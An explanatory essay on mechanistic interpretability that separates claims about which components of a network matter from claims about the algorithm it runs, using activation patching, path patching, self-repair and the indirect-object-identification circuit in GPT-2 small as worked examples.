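# Claims about components and circuits versus claims about algorithms in mechanistic interpretability

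## Two kinds of claim about what happens inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers change an intermediate step in a network's calculation and observe the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this field, which aims to find out how a network solves a whole class of problems, from older work that explained single decisions.

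Researchers draw two kinds of conclusion from such experiments. One is that certain parts of the network matter for some behaviour, or are enough to produce it. The other is that the network follows a particular algorithm, with steps a person could write down. The two conclusions need different evidence, though it is easy to move from one to the other.

### The network as a causal graph

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and carries one vector per position through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream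 does no processing itself, but each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in.

A layer contains two sorts of part. An attention head moves information between positions: it weights the tokens so far, takes a weighted mixture of what their vectors contain, and adds that mixture to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole layer in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step:

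$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads. Unrolling the recursion gives the final stream as the original token vector plus the outputs of every head and MLP. A final matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits, a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

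Because these additions accumulate, a head's output is available to every later layer. One can therefore draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each node to every later one. The graph is dense even for small models. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting the MLPs.

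This graph is already a causal model in the strict sense. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the other variables. A basic intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. In a trained network, the variables are the activations (the numbers that each part outputs on a given input), and the weights supply the mechanisms. Anyone with the weights can set any activation to any value, rerun the rest of the network and read off the exact result. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or manipulate the small-scale variables so precisely.

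The low-level causal facts about a network are all available, but they explain very little to a human. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a full trace of the network's computation on one input, which it calls the straightforward explanation. Such a trace always exists and even amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output, but it is useless to almost everyone. Researchers lack a much smaller description and some reason to believe that it is faithful to the full trace.

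Even the choice of nodes involves some judgement. An attention layer is usually written as one large matrix multiplying the stacked results of its heads. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum of separate contributions, one per head, which is why people can speak of "what head 9.9 does" (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero). Sharkey and colleagues caution that heads and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the architecture's own parts may be the wrong units. The word "component" covers any part one can intervene on, whether or not it is the right unit: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a subspace of the activations.

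### One sentence, changed in one place

The field's favourite test case is a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named indirect object identification, or IOI, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, which appears once, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

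Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Under the softmax, this equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to typical odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, since much of the rest went to words that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those words, and anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, so it isolates the choice between Mary and John from whether the model predicts a name at all.

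Stricter scoring gives lower figures. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) required the model's top choice among all tokens to be correct and measured 92% accuracy on their own sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% and treats the errors as an advantage because it needs failures to study. It attributes the task's long use to its single-token answers and the controlled variation in its templates.

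To find out which components are involved, researchers compare two inputs. The sentence above is the clean input. For the corrupted input, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the second "John" with "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference should change sign. The two sentences have the same length and the same grammar, and both are ordinary IOI sentences. Activation patching then takes three runs:

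1. Run the network on the clean sentence and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but when the calculation reaches the chosen component, say head 9.9, discard its output and insert the saved one. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.

If the logit difference in the third run moves back towards "Mary", the output of head 9.9 carries information that differs between the two sentences and affects the answer. Researchers usually repeat this for every head and plot the results.

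The transplant can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish the two directions. Patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other.

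Patching can only detect what differs between the two inputs. Both sentences are in English, describe a gift and need a name next, so a component that handles any of this will appear to play no part. Other altered inputs reveal components that respond to other properties. With "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the indirect object changes from Mary to John but stays the first name in the sentence, so patching no longer detects components that track only its position. With "Alice" as the giver, no name repeats, so patching detects components that respond to repetition itself. Mueller and colleagues say that the choice of altered input largely defines the task.

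Ablation is less precise. It aims to remove all of a component's information by overwriting its activation with zero, an average, noise, or its value on a random input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a baseline. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice.

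Researchers use these names loosely. Heimersheim and Nanda list "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "interchange intervention" as other terms for activation patching, and Mueller and colleagues use "activation patching" broadly enough to include zeroing activations.

### What each claim lets one predict

With these tools a researcher can say several different things about the sentence with Mary and John.

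"These heads matter" is a component-effect claim. It means that changing a given head in a given way lowers the logit difference by a certain amount on sentences of a certain type. One can use it to predict the effect of the same change on new sentences from the same templates, which helps in deciding where to look next or which part to edit. But Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that patching results do not extend beyond the inputs used. The claim also doesn't specify what the head contributes. The head might carry the name "John", the position of the first "John", or only a signal that something has repeated.

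A recovery claim, such as "these heads suffice", is a claim that a circuit (a chosen subgraph of the network's components and connections) still produces most of the network's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Recovery alone need not explain the behaviour. The complete network also counts as a circuit and recovers its own behaviour perfectly, but this does not help anyone understand it. Recovery becomes interesting when the circuit is small, though even a small circuit can be hard to understand.

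"The network finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other" is a different kind of claim, a high-level model claim. It means that the network computes the answer according to a small causal model, which has a variable for the repeated name and a rule that derives the answer from that variable. Wang and colleagues make all of these claims about one set of 26 heads. They describe the procedure in three steps and assign a class of heads to each.

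An algorithm applies to untested inputs, so it should predict behaviour on new kinds of sentence. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a remark, such as one about Mary having a good day, so that both names occur twice. A procedure that deletes repeated names should do worse on these sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher in 23.4% of cases. When the added remark mentioned John instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the wrong name scored higher in only 0.4% of cases, so the errors come from repeating Mary rather than from adding a sentence.

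This result partly confirms the prediction. Taken literally, the procedure deletes both names and has nothing left to output, yet the network still put the right name first in about three quarters of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand what happens in these sentences, and that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit. A network that merely counted names and preferred the rarer one would also struggle with two Johns and two Marys and do well with three Johns and one Mary, so outputs alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

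A claim about *how* the network computes must therefore imply predictions about its internals. Suppose some set of activations holds the repeated name. If we replace their values in the run on the original sentence with values from a sentence in which Mary repeats, the answer should change to "John". This is the same operation as a patch, but the high-level model now determines in advance what the output must be.

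The flip by itself would still be weak evidence, because copying the entire residual stream at the last position, just before the output, also flips the answer, whatever the algorithm. A better source sentence has Susan and John going to the store and John giving Susan a drink. Its repeated name is John, as in the original, but its answer is "Susan". The output should stay "Mary" if the transplanted activations hold the repeated name, and become "Susan" if they hold the finished answer. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of inputs can leave out the cases that distinguish two variables.

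### Circuit first or algorithm first

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) sorts mechanistic interpretability research into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. They test the circuit by measuring how closely its outputs match those of the full network. In "what-then-where", they first write down a candidate algorithm and then search the activations for places that could hold its variables. They test the match by intervening on a variable in the algorithm and on its supposed counterpart in the network, then checking whether the outputs agree.

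Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding roles for components and finding components for given roles. They give a good reason to start from the network, which is that networks often solve problems in ways people would not guess. A small transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock) used Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A search limited to familiar algorithms would have missed that. Méloux and colleagues concede that the algorithm-first strategy has a matching weakness, since no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to test.

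A failed search for an algorithm is also hard to interpret. Mueller and colleagues proposed that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and searched two models for a variable that represents the carry. They did no better than chance in one model and found faint signs of the variable in the other. Either the variable does not exist in these models, or it exists in a form that the search could not detect.

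Starting from the circuit also has a weakness, which is the step from "where" to "what". Once researchers have found a circuit, they interpret it using attention patterns, the inputs that activate a component most, and purpose-built experiments. Their interpretation depends a good deal on what they expect to see. In practice, researchers also mix the two strategies. Wang and colleagues worked circuit-first, tracing their circuit backwards from the output, head by head. But they had picked the task partly because it has an algorithm that a person can understand, so they had an algorithm in mind from the start.

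The split shows in how the field evaluates methods. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues has one track for locating circuits and another for locating causal variables. The tracks have separate metrics and leaderboards, and both include IOI. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a public competition built on the benchmark that also kept the tracks separate.

The goal of recovering an algorithm predates deep learning and comes from the study of brains. In 1976 Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, argued that the nervous system needs to be understood at four nearly independent levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. The version now in common use has three levels, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm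 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes as what problem the system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. Geiger and colleagues place the goal of mechanistic interpretability at the middle, algorithmic level, while *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists circuits and activation patching under implementation. Both placements are defensible, because the same patching experiment can support a claim about which head matters or about which variable the head carries. Marr and Poggio also held that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. Knowing the task therefore does not settle which algorithm GPT-2 small uses for the sentence about Mary and John. Deleting the repeated name and picking the rarer name both solve the task, and only examining the inside of the network can show which, if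 either, the model uses.

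## Claims that one component or path matters

Patching head 9.9 produces a single number, the logit difference of the altered run. To turn that number into a claim about the head's effect, a researcher has to state which other parts of the network could change in response to the patch and what the result was compared with. Different choices give different effects for the same head, occasionally with opposite signs.

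### Total, direct and indirect effects

A head such as 9.9 can influence the answer by adding to the logits directly and by changing what later heads and MLPs compute.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with definitions from causal inference. Let $Z$ be a component with ordinary value $z$, $Y$ the output of interest and $u$ the input text. The notation $do(Z=z')$ means overwriting $Z$ with $z'$, regardless of its inputs.

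$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z',\, M=m)) - Y(u)$$

$$\mathrm{IE} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z,\, M=\tilde m)) - Y(u)$$

Here $M$ stands for the other components, $m$ for their ordinary values on this input, and $\tilde m$ for the values they take once $Z$ has changed. The total effect (TE) is the effect of changing $Z$ and letting everything after it recompute, which is what ordinary patching and ablation measure. The direct effect (DE) is the effect of changing $Z$ while holding the other components at $m$. The indirect effect (IE) is the effect when $Z$ keeps its old value and the other components take the values $\tilde m$.

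The direct effect is easy to calculate in a transformer. With the final rescaling step held fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions, so the direct effect is the change in the component's output multiplied by the final matrix. Only components at the last position can directly affect the next token, because information at an earlier position must be carried forward by an attention head.

The total effect alone can mislead. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose output is $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $x$ copies the input $u$ and $f$ is a later component. In both of the following cases, $u = 2$ and the intervention sets $x$ to 0. In the first case, $f$ is a backup that outputs 0 while $x$ is intact and $u$ otherwise. The output is 2 before and after the intervention, so the total effect is 0, although the direct effect is −2 and the indirect effect is +2. In the second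 case, $f$ always outputs $-x$, cancelling $x$. The output is 0 before and after, and the total, direct and indirect effects are again 0, −2 and +2. Even all three effects together are therefore not enough to tell whether $f$ backs up $x$ or cancels it.

### The recovery fraction

Raw effects are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers usually divide by the size of the gap they started with:

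$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference (LD) is 3 on the clean sentence, −3 on the corrupted one, and 1.5 after a patch into the corrupted run. The patch raises LD by 4.5, and the gap between the clean and corrupted values is 6, so the recovery fraction is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

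A fraction below 0 means that the patch pushed the answer further from "Mary". If the patched run had given −4.2, the fraction would be −0.2. This happens with real heads. Wang and colleagues found two, 10.7 and 11.10, that attend to a name and lower its logit, and called them Negative Name Mover Heads. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched the heads of GPT-2 small one by one and also found strong negative recovery for 10.7. It calls 10.7 a "backup head", a term that Wang and colleagues use for a different group. The name is an interpretation added after the patch has established the sign of the effect.

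Fractions can also exceed 1. Zhang and Nanda measured 1.04 after restoring the outputs of a group of middle-layer heads. This can happen when a patch restores components that favour "Mary" while components that normally work against "Mary" stay corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a researcher who has found only half of the helpful components, and none of the harmful ones, may therefore seem to have recovered everything.

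Intermediate values can also be misleading. If a patch breaks the network so that every token gets the same logit, the logit difference is 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5 on the scale from −3 to 3. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately to see whether "Mary" went up or "John" merely came down.

The fractions for several components also don't have to add up to 1. If three components form a chain and each passes the whole signal to the next, restoring any one of them restores the answer, so each has a fraction of 1.

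### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for restoring a clean value in a corrupted run and "noising" for inserting a corrupted value into a clean run. Two small circuits show why neither test can replace the other.

Suppose components A and B feed a component C, and only C connects to the output. Here 1 stands for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one.

| Circuit | Denoise A (B stays corrupted) | Noise A (B stays clean) |
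|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, nothing recovers | 0 AND 1 = 0, the behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, the behaviour recovers | 0 OR 1 = 1, nothing breaks |

In the AND circuit, someone who only denoises will wrongly conclude that A and B don't matter, because restoring either one alone has no effect. Someone who only noises will make the same mistake with the OR circuit, because either input is enough on its own. Noising A and B together would reveal the OR gate, but the researcher has to know which two to pick, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs.

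*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general version for circuits built from such gates. Noising fully recovers AND gates but not OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. Both recover ADDER gates, whose inputs add up.

Denoising one component at a time can also favour late components, so a high score for one of them does not mean that the computation happens there. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted text, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word vectors, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it, so restoring it makes the earlier parts irrelevant.

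The usual labels, "necessary" for noising and "sufficient" for denoising, hide this. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a language model's answers), still uses them, and describes denoising as showing "which components alone flip the call". "Alone" is too strong, because the corrupted run still supplies everything the two inputs share, including the machinery that predicts a name in that place. "Necessary" can leave out components that matter. Noising either input of an OR gate by itself leaves the behaviour intact, so neither input counts as necessary, yet the behaviour fails when both are noised. Both labels are safe if the writer states the test, as in "sufficient to restore the answer when denoised on these sentence pairs".

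### The replacement value, the sentence pair and the metric

A component's score also depends on what replaces its activation. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping a key word for a similar one, and adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. When they restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on prompts about facts, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one under swapping, where the layer hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

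They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in ordinary use. On the sentence about Mary and John, the three heads that copy the answer to the output, which Wang and colleagues named Name Movers, normally give "Mary" 58% of their attention. After noise, they give 26% to "Mary" and 21% to the first "John". The patch that recovered 1.04 under swapping recovered only 0.49 under noise. Head 0.10 appeared to harm the task under noise, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

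Ablation raises the same worry, because the component may never produce the zero or average value that replaces its output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and average ablation as doses of the same intervention on a single scale, and marks the range of values natural to the network. Two researchers who both "ablate head 9.9" may therefore be using very different doses.

Activation patching can miss the most important heads, depending on the choice of sentence pair. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they detected only one of the three Name Movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. Wang and colleagues used this sensitivity deliberately when they patched the four S-Inhibition Heads with outputs from specially built sentences. If the source sentence swapped the positions of the two names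 but repeated the same name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. If it kept the positions but repeated the other name, the difference fell only to 1.77. The size of the heads' measured effect therefore depends on which property differs between the two sentences.

The same patch can score differently under different metrics. In the worked example, suppose the network gives all its probability to the two names. Logit differences of 3, −3 and 1.5 then correspond to probabilities for "Mary" of 95%, 5% and 82%. The patch recovers 0.75 of the gap in logit difference, 0.85 of the gap in probability, and all of the gap if the metric is whether the right name ranks first.

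Probability can also miss harmful heads. After Zhang and Nanda's swap, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, just short of their detection threshold, although its effect was clear from the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, but they advise computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work and disagreements between them are informative.

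Some published scores measure the combined effect of several components. Studies of factual recall often restore several neighbouring layers together and plot the result at the middle layer. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak from restoring them together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak from the summed effects. The layers in a window evidently work together, so the plotted score may be much higher than the middle layer could produce alone.

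### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream, so it doesn't show which path the effect took. If patching head 8.6 lowers the logit difference, the head might write towards "Mary" directly, or it might affect where a Name Mover head attends. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching can't distinguish a component that acts only through a second component from one that acts directly while the second component adjusts the result.

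Wang and colleagues devised path patching for this purpose. It needs a sender, here head 8.6, and one or more receivers, here the queries of the three Name Movers. A query is the vector that a head uses to decide which earlier positions to attend to. There are four runs:

1. Run the network on the original sentence and save all activations.
2. Run it on a new sentence, with three unrelated names in place of Mary and John, and save those activations too.
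3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give head 8.6 its output from the new sentence. Freeze every other head at its original output, and let the MLPs and rescaling steps recompute. Record the queries that the Name Movers would now form.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more, with only those recorded queries inserted. Let everything after them recompute, and read off the logit difference.

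Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks any route from 8.6 to a Name Mover that passes through another head. The fourth run then measures how much the answer depends on the remaining route. Wang and colleagues used this method to find that heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 affect the Name Movers' queries. When they patched all four routes at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

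If the receiver is the final residual stream, the procedure measures a head's direct effect on the logits. This definition of "direct effect" differs slightly from that of McGrath and colleagues, which freezes the MLPs between sender and receiver. Wang and colleagues let those MLPs respond, so the same head's direct effect can differ between the two definitions.

Path patching works on whole sets of routes too. Like an ordinary patch, it doesn't reveal what information travels along a route, so Wang and colleagues also needed the specially built sentences.

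### When later layers compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Head 10.7, which normally makes the right answer less likely, now made it slightly more likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups.

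McGrath and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. For 1,209 prompts about facts, they compared each layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the total effect of ablating the layer. In most layers and on most prompts, ablation did less damage than removing the direct contribution alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. They then measured every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation, which showed which layers compensated. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more.

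Late MLPs were a second source of compensation. In the intact model they often push down the leading answer, and they pushed less once the support for that answer had weakened. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together offset about 70% of the lost direct effect. A layer that directly contributes one logit would then appear to contribute only 0.3 when ablated. The paper named this the Hydra effect. Its results ruled out dropout as a general explanation, and it conjectured that the effect arises because training itself occasionally breaks components.

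Later work has confirmed self-repair but changed the explanation of its causes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary training text. The amount of repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss, so multiplying every ablation score by a constant cannot correct for it. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales everything when one contribution is removed and needs no backup component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair among attention scores, the numbers that determine which tokens a head attends to, in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models.

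*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examined how much of this compensation is repair. It ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of compensation. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppressed it less, 0.51 came from other components, and the remaining 0.14 came from the final normalisation. Compensation also appeared when the heads were damaged by storing their weights at very low precision, so it is not just a reaction to zeros.

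*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that the opposition exists before any ablation. On the sentences about Mary and John, all seven heads that fit its account were already pushing against the answer in the undamaged model. This matches the second version of the toy network, in which $f$ always cancels $x$. The two 2026 results are compatible because the 0.51 covers every component outside the identified suppressors and may also include some weakened opposition. Neither result supports the simple explanation that spare heads become active only after another component fails.

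The consequence for component-effect claims is the same under either account. A large total effect still shows that the output depends on the component, at least for the replacement value used, but a small total effect is poor evidence that the component does nothing in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may even be more robust to ablation.

### Where facts are found and where edits work

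If a component matters for a behaviour, one might expect it to be the place to change that behaviour. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with a form of denoising called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and restored one internal state at a time to see whether "Seattle" came back.

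Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. (The paper calls the drop the total effect and the recovery the indirect effect, so the indirect effect divided by the total effect gives the fraction recovered. McGrath and colleagues use the same terms differently.) At the last subject token, the MLPs' contribution peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

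They then built an editing method, ROME, on this conclusion. It treats an MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a key $k$, representing the subject, to a value $v$, representing what the model recalls. To insert a new fact, it solves for a matrix $\hat W$ with $\hat W k = v$ that disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. On one standard test the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, which seemed to confirm the location.

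In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts in the model GPT-J and edited each at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that editing methods usually change. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

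Some of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict. But that can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points, in an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

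Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows which states carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it. Many layers could hold a given fact, and an edit to one may override what the others contribute, so ROME's success at layer 6 is weak evidence that layer 6 stored the fact. They still think tracing revealed the role of early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token.

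Work from 2025 and 2026 supports a more qualified conclusion. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact, the location of the Eiffel Tower, with three phrasings and got layers 16, 12 and 20, so it is hard to say that any single layer holds the fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked positions. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers with the highest tracing scores. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict the earlier result from Hase and colleagues, because they compared individual facts rather than layers. Three ways of locating the facts agreed closely in both models, so a fault in tracing alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream.

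Finer localization may help more. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selected individual neurons and reported better edits than methods that choose whole layers by causal tracing. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of editing and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) report large gains over choosing components at random, contrary to its own general finding. It suggests that facts are a favourable case because MLP circuits tend to stay in place during further training. A traced location can thus be a useful first guess about where to edit, but researchers still have to test it by making the edit.

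### The most that one effect supports

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, leaving open what those parts compute. They treat the choice of dataset as part of the behaviour and warn that a small average error can hide a large one on some inputs. A claim about a component's effect should therefore specify the model, the inputs, the replacement value, the components left free to respond and the metric, and report its number as an average. Using the worked example's invented figures, the strongest sentence about head 9.9 would be: "When the second 'John' is changed to 'Mary' in sentences from these templates, restoring head 9.9's original output in GPT-2 small and letting all later components recompute closes 75% of the gap in logit difference on average."

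## Claims that a circuit recovers a behaviour

Recovery claims are about whether a small group of heads could produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Measuring one head's effect, even exactly, does not settle this.

### Two meanings of "recovery"

A circuit recovers a behaviour if the network still shows that behaviour when only the circuit is intact. A discovery method recovers a circuit if it selects the same heads or connections as a reference circuit that researchers already accept as correct. The reference circuit is either one that people found by hand or one they deliberately built into the network.

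A circuit can include most of the nodes in a known circuit and still fail to recover the behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) examined circuits that an automatic method had selected for the IOI task. The smallest one to include 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit recovered 0% of the behaviour. A few missing connections can cut the route to the output, however many of the right heads a circuit contains. A circuit can also recover the behaviour while sharing little with a known circuit, if the network has two routes to the same answer and each circuit uses a different one.

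### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when circuit $C$ is intact and everything else is ablated, and let $F(M)$ be the same quantity for the full network $M$. The notation $C \setminus K$ means the circuit with the components in $K$ ablated as well.

$$\text{Faithfulness: } |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

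$$\text{Completeness: } |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

$$\text{Minimality: for every } v \in C, \text{ some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ makes } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ large}$$

Their toy example is a network with two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, whose outputs feed an OR gate. $C_1$ alone is faithful, because one chain is enough to do the task. It is not complete, because ablating all of $C_1$ leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full network still does the task through $C_2$. The two chains together are complete. They are also minimal, but only because the criterion lets us choose a set $K$ of components to ablate first. Removing one component from $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ works, but it destroys the behaviour once we have ablated $C_2$.

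Faithfulness rules out a circuit that lacks a necessary component, completeness rules out one that omits backup components, and minimality rules out one with unnecessary components. The full network is faithful and complete, so only minimality rules it out. All three criteria depend only on which components are in the circuit, so they don't test claims about what a component computes.

Later papers usually report a normalised score. Hanna and colleagues use the formula for the recovery fraction, with the circuit's performance in place of the patched run's. Wang and colleagues instead give $F(C)$ as a percentage of $F(M)$, which amounts to setting the corrupted value to zero. The two scales give about the same score when the corrupted sentences leave both names about equally likely, as sentences with three different names do, but not when the corruption swaps the names. If the swap changes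 the full model's logit difference from 3 to −3, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 scores 50% on Hanna and colleagues' scale and 0% on Wang and colleagues' scale.

Like recovery fractions, these scores can be far above or below 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A score far above 1 is also a failure, because the circuit exaggerates the behaviour.

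### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. It contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain positions in the sentence.

| Class | Heads | Reported role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy "John" to the token after the first "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
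| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the last position and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names once the Name Movers are ablated |

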